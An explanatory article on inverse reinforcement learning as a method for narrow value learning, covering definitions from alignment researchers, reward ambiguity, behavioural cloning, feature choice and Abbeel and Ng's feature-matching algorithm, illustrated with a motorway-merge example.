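# Inverse reinforcement learning methods for narrow value learning

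## Narrow value learning and the inverse reinforcement learning problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises it. Researchers have mostly used IRL for what the AI safety literature calls narrow value learning, which means getting a system to do what people want within a limited domain without first working out everything they value.

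Driving is the usual example. Most drivers can merge onto a busy motorway, and cameras can record thousands of them doing it, but hardly anyone could write down a score that separates a good merge from a bad one. Abbeel and Ng chose driving in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) because it is hard to state exactly how its different aims trade off. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) try writing a reward for the merge by hand, giving +1 to an action that narrows the difference between the two cars' speeds near the junction and −1 to an action that widens it. This rewards speed matching but leaves out keeping a safe distance from the car in front and not cutting in on the car behind. The designer has to find the weight of each aim against the others by trial and error.

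IRL is for tasks where people want the behaviour itself and the reward is only a means of getting it. In the lecture notes *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks what a person is optimising when riding a bicycle. He also remarks that learning a reward from behaviour is not obviously sensible in finance, where the costs and rewards are already real quantities.

### Two definitions of narrow value learning

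In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano contrasts two ways a system could learn what a person wants and help them get it. An ambitious value learner learns the person's preferences over very long-term outcomes, well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. Over months and years, it might adopt subgoals quite unlike the person's own. A narrow value learner learns the subgoals and instrumental values (things wanted for what they lead to) that the person is already pursuing, such as booking an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing new ones. It may correct mistakes that the person would recognise as mistakes, but it does not do something wildly different for their supposed long-term good.

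Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defines narrow value learning slightly differently, as producing behaviour that people want in some narrow domain, without expecting that behaviour to generalise to novel circumstances. Christiano's definition depends on what the system learns, whereas Shah's depends on what it does. For example, a program that imitates a driver's steering may contain nothing that anyone would call a preference. It still counts under Shah's definition if it drives well, but it seems not to count under Christiano's. When a reader raised this, Shah answered that he thought both definitions described the same thing, because a sufficiently good imitator would have to learn instrumental goals internally to work. That is plausible for a hard domain but less so for an easy one, where a lookup from lane position to steering angle might be enough.

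Shah's version has the advantage of allowing degrees. An algorithm that learns which food a person likes is very specific to its domain, while one that learns their life goals and helps achieve them is very general. If the domain is extended to every possible input, the result resembles ambitious value learning with an added method for producing the behaviour.

Ambitious value learning is much harder. *What is ambitious value learning?* mostly assumes unlimited computing power and data and asks whether ambitious value learning is possible even then. Christiano thinks it is unclear how anyone would do it under those assumptions. The system would need to judge matters on which people give inconsistent answers, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and matters for which they have hardly begun to form criteria, such as population ethics or unforeseen technologies. The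 same algorithm can therefore succeed at narrow value learning and fail at ambitious value learning, as when a learned reward makes a car merge well but has little to do with what the driver cares about in life. Shah thinks that nearly all work on learning preferences, including most IRL, aims at narrow value learning, and that the early IRL algorithms were meant to match the demonstrator rather than do better.

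Christiano acknowledges that narrow value learning may be of limited use to people worried about very capable systems, because a clever enough machine could make plans far better than human plans, and a system that only fixes recognisable mistakes gives up that advantage. He nevertheless expects narrow learning to go further than it first appears to. Some instrumental goals are clear and long-lived, such as staying in effective control of the AI systems one deploys, and a system could use all its ingenuity to pursue them. It could also remove errors from people's own deliberation, or help people with short-term goals while they make the sophisticated plans themselves. He adds that the connection between narrow value learning and the control of superintelligent systems is not well understood. His arguments concern what might work and are not backed by experiments.

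### Can instrumental values travel?

Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, objected to Shah that an instrumental value lasts only as long as the conditions that make it useful. For example, people want US dollars because dollars buy things, and they would stop wanting them if dollars bought nothing. It is unclear how a system that has learned only that people want dollars would find out that this reason no longer holds.

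Shah first answered that by default it would not, and that someone has to work actively to keep the system on track. Dai then imagined a massive devaluation of the dollar while the user is asleep, during which the system sells all the user's other possessions for dollars. Shah said he had in mind gradual drift, not a sudden collapse. He thought the system could work out for itself when it needed more data, and until then could carry on as before, keeping the user's options open where it was unsure. Dai objected that keeping options open seems simple only to someone who knows what the options are for. He compared it to extending a big multiplication table, which is easy for someone who understands multiplication but hopeless for someone who has only memorized the entries.

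Dai also distinguished two things a system might learn about resources. The first is how much each resource is worth per gram in the circumstances the system has seen, which is fairly easy to learn but generalises badly. The second is the general concept of a resource, which would let the system work out in new circumstances what counts as a resource and how to trade one against another. Shah said he meant something closer to the second. Dai doubted that a system could have this concept without at least a rough idea of what the resources would ultimately be used for. He argued that humans can apply it on one another's behalf because they already have a fairly good idea of each other's terminal values, the things people want for their own sake.

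In reply, Shah conceded most of the premise. He expects a capable system to have learned something about terminal values (people don't want to die, and would rather be happy than suffer) and to use it to work out narrower ones, but not to be able to turn it into a function it could maximise directly. He asked readers to treat much of this as speculation. Narrow value learning survives the objection, but it now differs from ambitious value learning less in what the system knows than in how it uses that knowledge. The objection hardly matters for a motorway merge, because the conditions that make the driver's subgoals useful don't change. It matters more as the domain widens or the period lengthens. Shah holds that a system acting on its own for centuries with only narrow value learning would need a continuing source of human feedback, because people's instrumental values would change.

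### The decision process behind the reward

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of the task and a model of how people choose. The usual model of the task is a Markov decision process. Arora and Doshi define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the merge, a state records the positions and speeds of the nearby cars, the actions include braking and accelerating, and T gives the chance that braking now leaves a ten-metre gap one second later.

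The other terms build on these. The numbers in the examples are invented.

- Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, a hard brake ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a hard brake now.
- A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. For instance: with a gap of 30 metres and matched speeds, move over with probability 0.95 and wait with probability 0.05.
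- The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, often the best one. Moving over may earn nothing this second and still have a high action value, because a clear lane follows.
- A linear reward has the form R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists measured features of the state and w lists their weights. Let the features be speed in tens of metres per second and a 1 whenever the gap is too short, with weights 1 and −5. A car at 20 metres per second with too short a gap then scores 2 − 5 = −3.
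- The feature expectations μ(π) are the average discounted total of each feature under a policy, μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)]. With γ = 0.9, a car that always drives at 20 metres per second with safe gaps has μ = (20, 0).

With a linear reward, the value of a policy is w·μ(π). The steady driver above has a value of 20. A driver who tailgates forever at 30 metres per second has μ = (30, 10), which gives a value of 30 − 50 = −20. Changing the weight on short gaps from −5 to −0.5 raises the tailgater's value to 25, above the steady driver's. Hand-tuning a reward goes wrong in this way, when the features are right but the weights are wrong. Two policies with the same feature expectations also have the same value whatever the weights are, so a learner can match the demonstrator's value under a linear reward without identifying that reward.

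The model of how people choose has to allow for the fact that they do not always take the best action. The standard choice is the Boltzmann-rational model:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions b, and β ≥ 0 is the rationality parameter. If merging now has an action value of 2 and waiting has a value of 1, the driver merges half the time at β = 0, about 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 5.

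The exponential is less arbitrary than it looks, because two different assumptions about how people choose lead to it. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace it to the study of discrete choice, which was used early on to model how people choose between modes of urban transport. If a person perceives each option's reward plus a random error, and the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), then the probability of preferring one option to another is exactly exponential in the rewards, as in the formula above. Zeng and colleagues also derive an exponential rule by assuming that the person maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from a default way of choosing. Their β multiplies that penalty, so a large β means noisier choice, the reverse of the convention here.

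These derivations also show that the model assumes errors are independent across options and depend only on value, so mistakes that lose more value are rarer. A driver who never checks the left mirror violates this assumption by repeatedly making the same high-loss mistake. The formula also requires the full set of available actions, which Zeng and colleagues count as a limitation.

### The inverse problem and its trivial solution

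Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 1998. Arora and Doshi report that one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, whose rewards are difficult to specify. Two years later, Andrew Ng and Russell published the first algorithms for the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The learner gets the whole decision process except the reward, and either the demonstrator's full policy or a finite set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. It must find a reward function under which that behaviour is optimal. Ng and Russell wanted to model natural behaviour, but also to build an agent that can "behave successfully in a particular domain", as quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This second aim is narrow value learning in Shah's sense, though the term came later.

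A reward of zero everywhere trivially solves the problem as stated. Every policy then collects a total of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's. This reward explains a careful driver and a reckless one equally well, and it would give a car no incentive to stay on the road.

Ng and Russell's condition for optimality gives the same result in symbols. Take rewards that depend only on the state, and suppose for simplicity that the demonstrator takes the same action, number 1, in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under that action and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The values of the states under the demonstrator's policy are V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, action 1 leads on average to states at least as valuable as any other action would. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives it, for every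 other action a:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

If R = 0, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds for any matrices. Excluding the zero reward would not help much, because a reward of 7 in every state also satisfies the condition, as no action can then change the total. And if some informative reward satisfies the condition, so does that reward multiplied by any positive number. More data does not remove the ambiguity either. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell's 1998 paper with observing that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

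Every IRL method therefore uses a further principle to choose among the rewards that fit. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed policy outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, which they could find by linear programming. Other methods start from a prior over rewards, or choose the maximum-entropy distribution over behaviour that agrees with the demonstrations.

Replacing strict optimality with the Boltzmann-rational model helps narrow down the possible rewards. Under that model, a driver with zero reward would pick every action equally often, so seeing a driver wait for a safe gap 95 times in 100 is strong evidence against the zero reward. But some ambiguity remains. Adding the same constant to the reward of every option does not change the choice probabilities, and Zeng and colleagues note that even with comparisons between options, the best-fitting reward is generally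 not unique unless someone fixes the reward of a reference action beforehand. The demonstrations cannot confirm whatever principle a method adds, so a learned reward always depends partly on someone's choice of method.

### Copying the actions instead

If the aim is only good behaviour in a limited domain, the learner may not need to infer a reward. The obvious alternative is behavioural cloning, which *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes as supervised regression of actions on observations. The learner treats each recorded situation as an input and the demonstrator's action as the correct label. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates the difference with routes through a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular intersection, whereas IRL looks for the reward that best explains the routes.

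Behavioral cloning is much simpler than IRL. It needs no transition probabilities, has no ambiguity about rewards to resolve, and never has to solve a decision process, which many IRL algorithms do repeatedly. It may well be the better choice for a short task with plenty of data.

Cloning's weakness is that errors compound. It trains on the states that the demonstrator visited. If the copy makes a small mistake and drifts towards the kerb, where a competent driver seldom goes, it has few examples of how to get back. It is then more likely to err again and move further from the data. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake. If the probability of a mistake is 0.001 at each step, the copy then spends an average of about 4.9 steps off course over 100 steps and about 18.8 over 200, nearly four times as many for twice as many steps. If it could recover at once from every mistake,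 the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Real tasks fall somewhere between, depending on how easily mistakes can be corrected and whether the demonstrations happen to include recoveries.

If a learner's reward scores distance from the lane centre, and the learner has a model of how steering moves the car, then after drifting to the kerb it can work out that steering back is worthwhile, even though no demonstrator showed it that. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi explain that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy unusable, but the reward still defines the goal, so a planner can compute a new policy from it. University of Toronto lecture slides on apprenticeship learning describe applying this to a four-legged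 robot. The trainers labelled about 20 foot placements and a body path on one fairly simple board, the algorithm learned a reward from those labels, and the robot then planned its way across terrain held out from training.

This advantage is limited because the learner fitted its weights on the demonstrator's states, and a reward that fits there may be wrong at the kerb. The ambiguity makes this worse, since two rewards that explain the motorway data equally well can disagree about a gravel track, and the method's added principle determines which one the car uses there. Shah describes only a hope that IRL biases the learner in a helpful direction, so that it needs fewer demonstrations and generalises "a little bit". He says that the few algorithms built to cope with changed conditions are meant for relatively small changes.

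Christiano thinks the difference between IRL and cloning is more than a helpful bias. A learner with limited capacity can end up acting differently under the two approaches, even after training is complete. Suppose a person does X half the time and Y half the time, and the learner can reproduce the details of X but not of Y. X could be an ordinary merge into a wide gap, and Y a merge that the driver negotiates through glances and hand signals that the car's sensors miss. Cloning tries to match both frequencies, so the copy does X half the time and something erratic the other half, when it tries and fails to do Y. An IRL learner instead infers that X earns a decent reward, since otherwise the person would not keep doing it, so it settles on X and does not attempt Y. The example depends on X being a tolerable substitute whenever the person would have done Y. If drivers negotiate only when no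 wide gap is coming, a car that always waits for one will get stuck at the end of the slip road.

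## Choosing the domain, the features and the demonstrations

Fitting a reward for the motorway merge requires several decisions beforehand, most of which you can't correct later using the demonstrations. One is which situations the reward must cover. A reward for merging in daylight on dry roads doesn't need features for grip or visibility. If it must also cover wet roads after dark, it needs both, and the demonstrations need to include those conditions, because the data give no evidence about the weight of a feature that never varies.

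The reward can depend only on what the state description includes. If the description leaves out the indicator light of the car behind, no reward can explain a driver who waits for that light. If the description is very full and there are only a few demonstrations, some of its features will match the person's behaviour by accident. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses 97 numbers per state for a task in which a robot arm moves a coffee cup past a laptop.

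The learner also needs a model of the dynamics, meaning how actions change the state. Ng and Russell took the dynamics as known, but in practice the model may be wrong. If it predicts that a car can stop in 40 metres when the car really needs 60, drivers who brake 60 metres out will appear to brake early for no reason, and the learner may conclude that they like long gaps.

The designer must also choose the demonstrators. Arora and Doshi mention NGSIM, a collection of real traffic recordings from which a learner could infer a typical driver's preferences, and a helicopter project that learned preferences over 24 features from an expert pilot. Ordinary drivers are easier to record in large numbers than experts, but the recordings include their bad habits.

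### Features chosen by hand

The simplest way to get features is for a designer to write them down. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues gave a robot arm three features: the sum of squared velocities along its path, the total distance between the cup and the table, and a penalty for coming within a set radius of a laptop. A reward built from these has only three weights to fit and is easy to interpret.

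A hand-written feature can be named for the right concept but measure it with the wrong formula. In a study by Bobu and colleagues, the feature for keeping a cup near a table adds up the cup's distance from the table at every point of the path, so the best path lowers the cup to table height at once and keeps it there. Most people asked to keep the cup near the table lowered it gradually, which is suboptimal under that formula. A single demonstration left several feature weightings plausible, but all 12 together pointed to the right one.

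A missing feature does more harm, because the learner may credit something correlated with it. Suppose a driver chooses between 20 and 30 metres per second. The true reward gives 1 point per ten metres per second and takes off 3 for driving fast on a wet road. The learner has no measure of wetness, but it does record whether the wipers are on, and in every recording the wipers are on exactly when the road is wet. It can fit the data perfectly by taking off 3 for driving fast with the wipers on. With a Boltzmann-rational driver and β = 1, the chances of driving fast are:

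| Situation | In the recordings? | Driver | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, wipers off | Yes | 73% | 73% |
| Wet road, wipers on | Yes | 12% | 12% |
| Wet road after the rain, wipers off | No | 12% | 73% |
| Dry road, washing the windscreen | No | 73% | 12% |

To correct the mistake, the learner needs both a wetness feature and some recordings made after the rain has stopped. A thousand more recordings of the same kind would not expose the mistake, and if only the feature were added, the learner could split the 3 points between wetness and wipers in any proportion and fit equally well.

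### Detecting a missing feature

Sometimes a missing feature does show, because no available reward explains the behaviour well. Bobu and colleagues turned this into a test using the rationality parameter β. They model the probability of a path x as

P(x | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β θ·Φ(x))

where Φ(x) lists the path's feature totals and θ the weights, here treated as costs. Researchers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues instead compute a joint probability distribution over θ and β. If some set of weights explains the person's path, a high β fits best with those weights. If none does, every set of weights fits best with β near zero, which amounts to treating the person as acting at random. They keep θ at length 1, because doubling the weights and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged.

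Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. When they were told to keep away from the laptop, which the learner had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. The other two came too close to the laptop, which lowered the best-fitting β for the whole set to about 1, compared with 100 for a single good demonstration. When people were told to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the learner had no feature for, the probability spread evenly over all the weightings and concentrated at the lowest values of β, as it should when a feature is missing.

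It failed when they repeated the second instruction from a different starting position. Some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and from one of these the learner inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other participants took the shortest path that cleared their body and ignored the laptop. Their demonstrations fitted the laptop feature badly, so confidence for the whole group was lower than it would have been with the right feature. The test therefore works only if some demonstrations break the correlation between the two features. No demonstration does this with the wipers, so β would stay high.

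A low β can also result from either a missing feature or a clumsy demonstrator, and β alone doesn't distinguish them. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, and that this is more likely when its set of possible rewards is more expressive, because some reward will then fit almost any single demonstration. Their tests used only a few features. In that setting, a low β is a good reason to stop and ask the person what they meant, though a high β is only weak evidence that the features are complete.

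### Adding features from data, people and language models

One way to fill a gap in the features is to construct new ones from the recorded data. *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) tested this on a simulated highway with many irrelevant features. When the expert drove lawfully, the paper's method mispredicted 22.9% of the expert's actions, compared with 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which used the features as given, and 42.7% for a random baseline. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also drove at an average speed of 1.05, while the expert averaged 2.41. A rival method that was given a relevant speed feature at the start matched the expert's average speed exactly, but videos showed it speeding in the right-hand lane, which the lawful expert did not do. Evaluations that rely on one summary statistic can miss such failures.

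Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use polynomials of the state variables as candidate features. If x is a car's speed, the candidates include x and x², and a policy that matches the expert's average of both also matches the mean and spread of the expert's speed. They then select candidates by how strongly the features correlate with the probability of the trajectories. Neither building nor selecting features this way can supply information missing from the recorded variables, so no polynomial of speed and wiper position can measure how wet the road is once the rain has stopped.

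People can also teach a feature directly. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduces feature traces, in which a person moves the robot from states where the missing feature is high to states where it is low. A trace covers bad states that a good demonstration would avoid. In experiments and a user study, learning from traces needed less data and generalised better than learning a neural-network reward from demonstrations alone. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) combines traces with the detection of missing features. When the robot detects that it lacks a feature, the person teaches it and the robot updates its reward. Some features may be too abstract to teach by moving a robot arm.

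Recent work uses language models to suggest features instead. Peng and colleagues' method fits a reward on the current features, computes the best path under it, and gives a language model that path and the human's. The model suggests the feature most likely to explain the difference and writes code to measure it, and the method then refits the weights. This repeats until the two paths are close enough. On a scale where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst, the method scored between 0.99 and 1.00 in three small mazes after the researchers moved the goal, and 0.90 in a task where a robot arm had to keep a cup from passing over a laptop. But the simulations measured closeness on the true features, which nobody has in practice. Peng and colleagues say that a person's judgement would ideally replace this check. The method also needs a visible difference between the paths, so it couldn't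 find a missing feature while the wipers accounted for all of the human's behaviour.

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, use language to remove irrelevant information. A person adds an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", and a language model marks each of 19 state components as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). Training then minimises

L_IRL + λ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

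summed over the demonstrated states. L_IRL measures how badly the reward r fits the demonstrations, and s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with random noise added to component j. The second term penalises the reward for changing when only an irrelevant component has changed. Hwang and colleagues prefer this to deleting those components, because the language model sometimes marks one wrongly and a deletion would lose it altogether. If the instruction is only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and guesses what the person was avoiding. They report up to 15% better performance than earlier language-conditioned methods and up to 4.7 times less data, both of which are best cases.

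In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes the whole reward as a program, and an evolutionary search improves it against expert trajectories. The advantage is that a person can read the program and might notice a line about wipers. All three methods rely on the language model to identify what usually matters in a task. That should help with wet roads and laptops, but less with a preference peculiar to one person.

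### Demonstrations that settle a trade-off

Even with the right features, a demonstration may provide little information about their weights. A driver who joins an empty motorway doesn't have to choose between speed and a safe gap, so the demonstration doesn't show how the driver weighs them. If a driver in traffic gives up 2 points' worth of speed to avoid a short gap, the weight on short gaps must be −2 or lower, assuming the driver chooses optimally. If on a busier day the same driver accepts a short gap to avoid losing 6 points' worth of speed, the weight must be −6 or higher. The weight is therefore between −6 and −2.

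Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted feature totals after taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrator's policy. Ng and Russell's condition for optimality then takes this form, where a is the demonstrator's action and b is any other:

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Each inequality rules out the weights on one side of a plane, and a demonstration is informative if its inequalities rule out many of the possible weights. One example is a grid of six cells, white or grey, with the goal in the top left corner. One optimal demonstration shows that neither colour is worth seeking and that grey is no better than white, but the two might be equally bad. A demonstration from the top right corner, where the demonstrator takes a longer route to avoid the grey cell, narrows the possible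 weights as much as seeing the entire optimal policy would.

Brown and Niekum's algorithm looks for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a task. It lists the inequalities that define the optimal policy, drops the redundant ones, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that covers the most of those remaining. On 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, it chose about 17 state–action pairs on average, and a learner trained on them took a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method, which picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of possible reward weights, stopped at about 8 pairs even in its most thorough version, and its learner was wrong in 18.6% of states. Brown and Niekum's algorithm needs the true reward as input. It can therefore measure how hard a task is to teach, or help a teacher who has already written the reward down, but it can't choose demonstrations for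 someone who can recognize good behavior but can't specify the reward.

### Doing a task and teaching it

Human teachers do some of this selection unprompted. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, each with 60 people. In the first, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. The "doing" group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the "showing" group earned one based on how well a partner did after watching their moves. For two of the goals, some routes made the destination clearer than others. The showing group took a clearer route in an average of 1.82 of the three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

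The second experiment used orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty. People who were showing the task visited a wider range of safe colours and often retraced their steps, revisiting 1.38 states on average, compared with 0.10 for people who were just doing the task. The two groups earned about the same. When Ho and colleagues gave both sets of paths to a standard IRL algorithm, it recovered the true reward more accurately from the showing group, although it was not designed to account for teaching.

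Part of that success may come from Ho and colleagues' restriction that only the goal tile could have a positive weight. Without it, the algorithm would naturally infer that purple tiles are worth points when someone keeps circling on them. A learner that assumes efficient behaviour can misunderstand a teacher's exaggeration in this way.

Brown and Niekum therefore built a learner that assumes its demonstrations were chosen to teach. It favours rewards under which the demonstrations look both optimal and well chosen, and a parameter λ sets the weight of the second condition. It can then learn from what the teacher left out, on the assumption that a teacher with different preferences would have picked a different example. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random rewards, it learned from fewer demonstrations than the standard version. Their teaching algorithm had generated those demonstrations,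 so the result doesn't show how well the learner would do with human teachers. Assuming that demonstrations were chosen to teach would be harmful with ordinary traffic recordings, because drivers merging onto a motorway aren't trying to teach anything.

### What to record for later checks

Whoever collects the data should record what they told the demonstrators to do and whether anyone was trying to teach. They should also set some demonstrations aside before fitting. If the wipers match the weather in every recording, a random tenth is a poor test set because the wrong reward will predict it perfectly. Peng and colleagues test on scenes where the goal or an object has moved. The equivalent for the merge would be to hold back all the recordings from one junction, or all those made just after rain.

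The record should also include what the demonstrator could perceive. If a lorry hid an approaching car, pulling out in front of the car is no evidence of whether the driver likes short gaps. Adding a spoken explanation may not solve this. *Show or Tell?*, using a cooperative teaching game, found that differences in what teacher and learner perceive disrupt teaching by language more than teaching by demonstration, though demonstrations were less likely to convey nuance.

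The options matter for the same reason. A driver who takes a short gap at the end of the slip road may have had no alternative but to stop. If the data include "wait for the next gap" as an option, the learner will infer that the driver rejected it.

Finally, the designer should list the situations deliberately left out, such as snow, roadworks or towing a caravan. The fitted reward will still assign scores in these situations, and the scores won't show that the demonstrations didn't include them.

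## Fitting a reward by matching the demonstrator's feature totals

Among the rewards that satisfy their optimality condition, Ng and Russell preferred those that make it costly to deviate from the demonstrator's policy. Their linear programme maximises

Σₛ min_{a≠1} (P₁(s) − Pₐ(s)) V − λ Σₛ |R(s)|, where V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

while keeping the condition satisfied and every |R(s)| within a fixed limit. P₁(s) is the row of P₁ for state s, so the first sum measures how much the demonstrator would lose in each state by taking the next-best action once. The second sum favours rewards that are zero in most states. Without the limit, the programme could keep raising its score by doubling the reward.

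Suppose a driver can choose at every step between a clear lane and a blocked one, and always chooses the clear lane. The condition then reduces to R(clear) ≥ R(blocked). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the programme gives the clear lane 1 and the blocked lane −1 for any λ below 2. For any λ above 2, it gives both lanes zero, which is the trivial reward again. The bounds determine the size of the reward, so the result doesn't show whether the driver dislikes the blocked lane slightly or intensely.

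*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also covers the more realistic case in which the learner has nothing but recorded demonstrations. As Juneja (2020) summarises it, the algorithm finds feature weights under which the demonstrator does better than a list of other policies, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) describe this algorithm as an important first step but not very practical or efficient.

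### Abbeel and Ng's algorithm

Abbeel and Ng kept this loop but gave it a different goal. They looked for a policy whose feature expectations are close to the demonstrator's, which they write as μ_E, whether or not the reward is right. The margin form of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations, μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin: t = max_w min_j w·(μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾).
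3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for the reward w·φ(s), add its feature expectations to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the same calculation as training a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the widest gap between two sets of points. The demonstrator's feature totals are on one side of the gap and those of the learner's policies are on the other.

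The projection form needs no such solver. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies found so far, and uses the difference μ_E − μ̄ as the reward weights. After computing the best policy for those weights, with feature expectations μ, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line through μ̄ and μ:

μ̄_new = μ̄ + [(μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²] (μ − μ̄)

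Matching feature expectations is enough because of a two-line argument. Let π be a policy with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε. Then for any weights w of length at most 1,

|value of π − value of demonstrator| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|
≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The second line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The argument holds for every such w, including the true one, so we don't need to know the true w. It requires the true reward to be linear in the features. Abbeel and Ng show that if it isn't, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest error the features leave in the reward at any state. This bound is useful when the error is small, but less so when the features omit wetness, which is worth 3 points.

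### A worked example

Suppose the first feature is speed and the second counts short gaps to the car ahead. The demonstrator's discounted totals are (6, 2), and the learner's first policy, which drives slowly and tailgates, has totals of (2, 6). These numbers are again invented.

| Round | Reward weights | Best policy's totals | Closest mixture | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (2, 6) | (2, 6) | 5.66 |
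| 1 | (4, −4) | (8, 3) | (6.8, 3.6) | 1.79 |
| 2 | (−0.8, −1.6) | (5, 1) | (5.79, 2.14) | 0.25 |

The first weights are (6, 2) − (2, 6) = (4, −4), which reward speed and penalise short gaps. The best policy for these weights has totals of (8, 3), and the mixture closest to the demonstrator is 80% of the way from (2, 6) to (8, 3). This mixture is slightly too fast, so the second weights penalise speed. After the second round, the remaining difference is about (0.21, −0.14), which would reward speed again.

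With a tolerance of 0.3, the algorithm stops here. The current mixture's value is within 0.25 of the demonstrator's for any weights of length at most 1, but the algorithm hasn't established whether speed is good or bad. Each set of weights describes how the current mixture's feature totals still differ from the demonstrator's, so it depends on which policies were found earlier. The guarantee doesn't cover using the last weights to plan in a new city.

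The result is also a mixture of whole policies. At the start of each trip, the learner draws one policy to follow throughout, choosing the first about 9% of the time, the second 35% and the third 56%. So about one trip in eleven is slow and full of short gaps, and only the average matches the demonstrator. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to turn any such mixture into a single policy with the same expected value. The method averages the discounted number of times the policies take each action in each state, then chooses actions in those proportions. In Abbeel and Ng's paper, a person can instead inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one. At least one policy scores at most ε below the demonstrator under the true reward, but the algorithm can't identify which.

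### How many demonstrations it needs

For k features with values between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng prove that both forms stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. That assumes the learner knows μ_E, which in practice it has to estimate from m recorded trajectories. To come within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

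For 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this comes to 2,000 × log(400), or about 12,000 trajectories. Rewards in this setting are at most 1 per step, so an error of 1 is a tenth of the largest possible total, which is 10. Halving the error would quadruple the number of trajectories.

This number is sufficient in the worst case, but Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiment needed far fewer trajectories. The grids had 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions carried a reward, and 30% of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. With a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories to get within a tenth of the largest possible total, but a few were enough to bring performance close to the expert's. A learner that copied the expert's action in familiar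 states and moved at random elsewhere needed many more. Two others, which used the same action probabilities throughout a region, never came close to the expert's performance because no such policy was good enough.

The experiment was favourable in some ways, since the expert was optimal, the learner knew how actions change the state, and the features matched the true reward exactly. Abbeel and Ng also scored the best policy on the learner's list, and they could identify it only because they had written the reward themselves.

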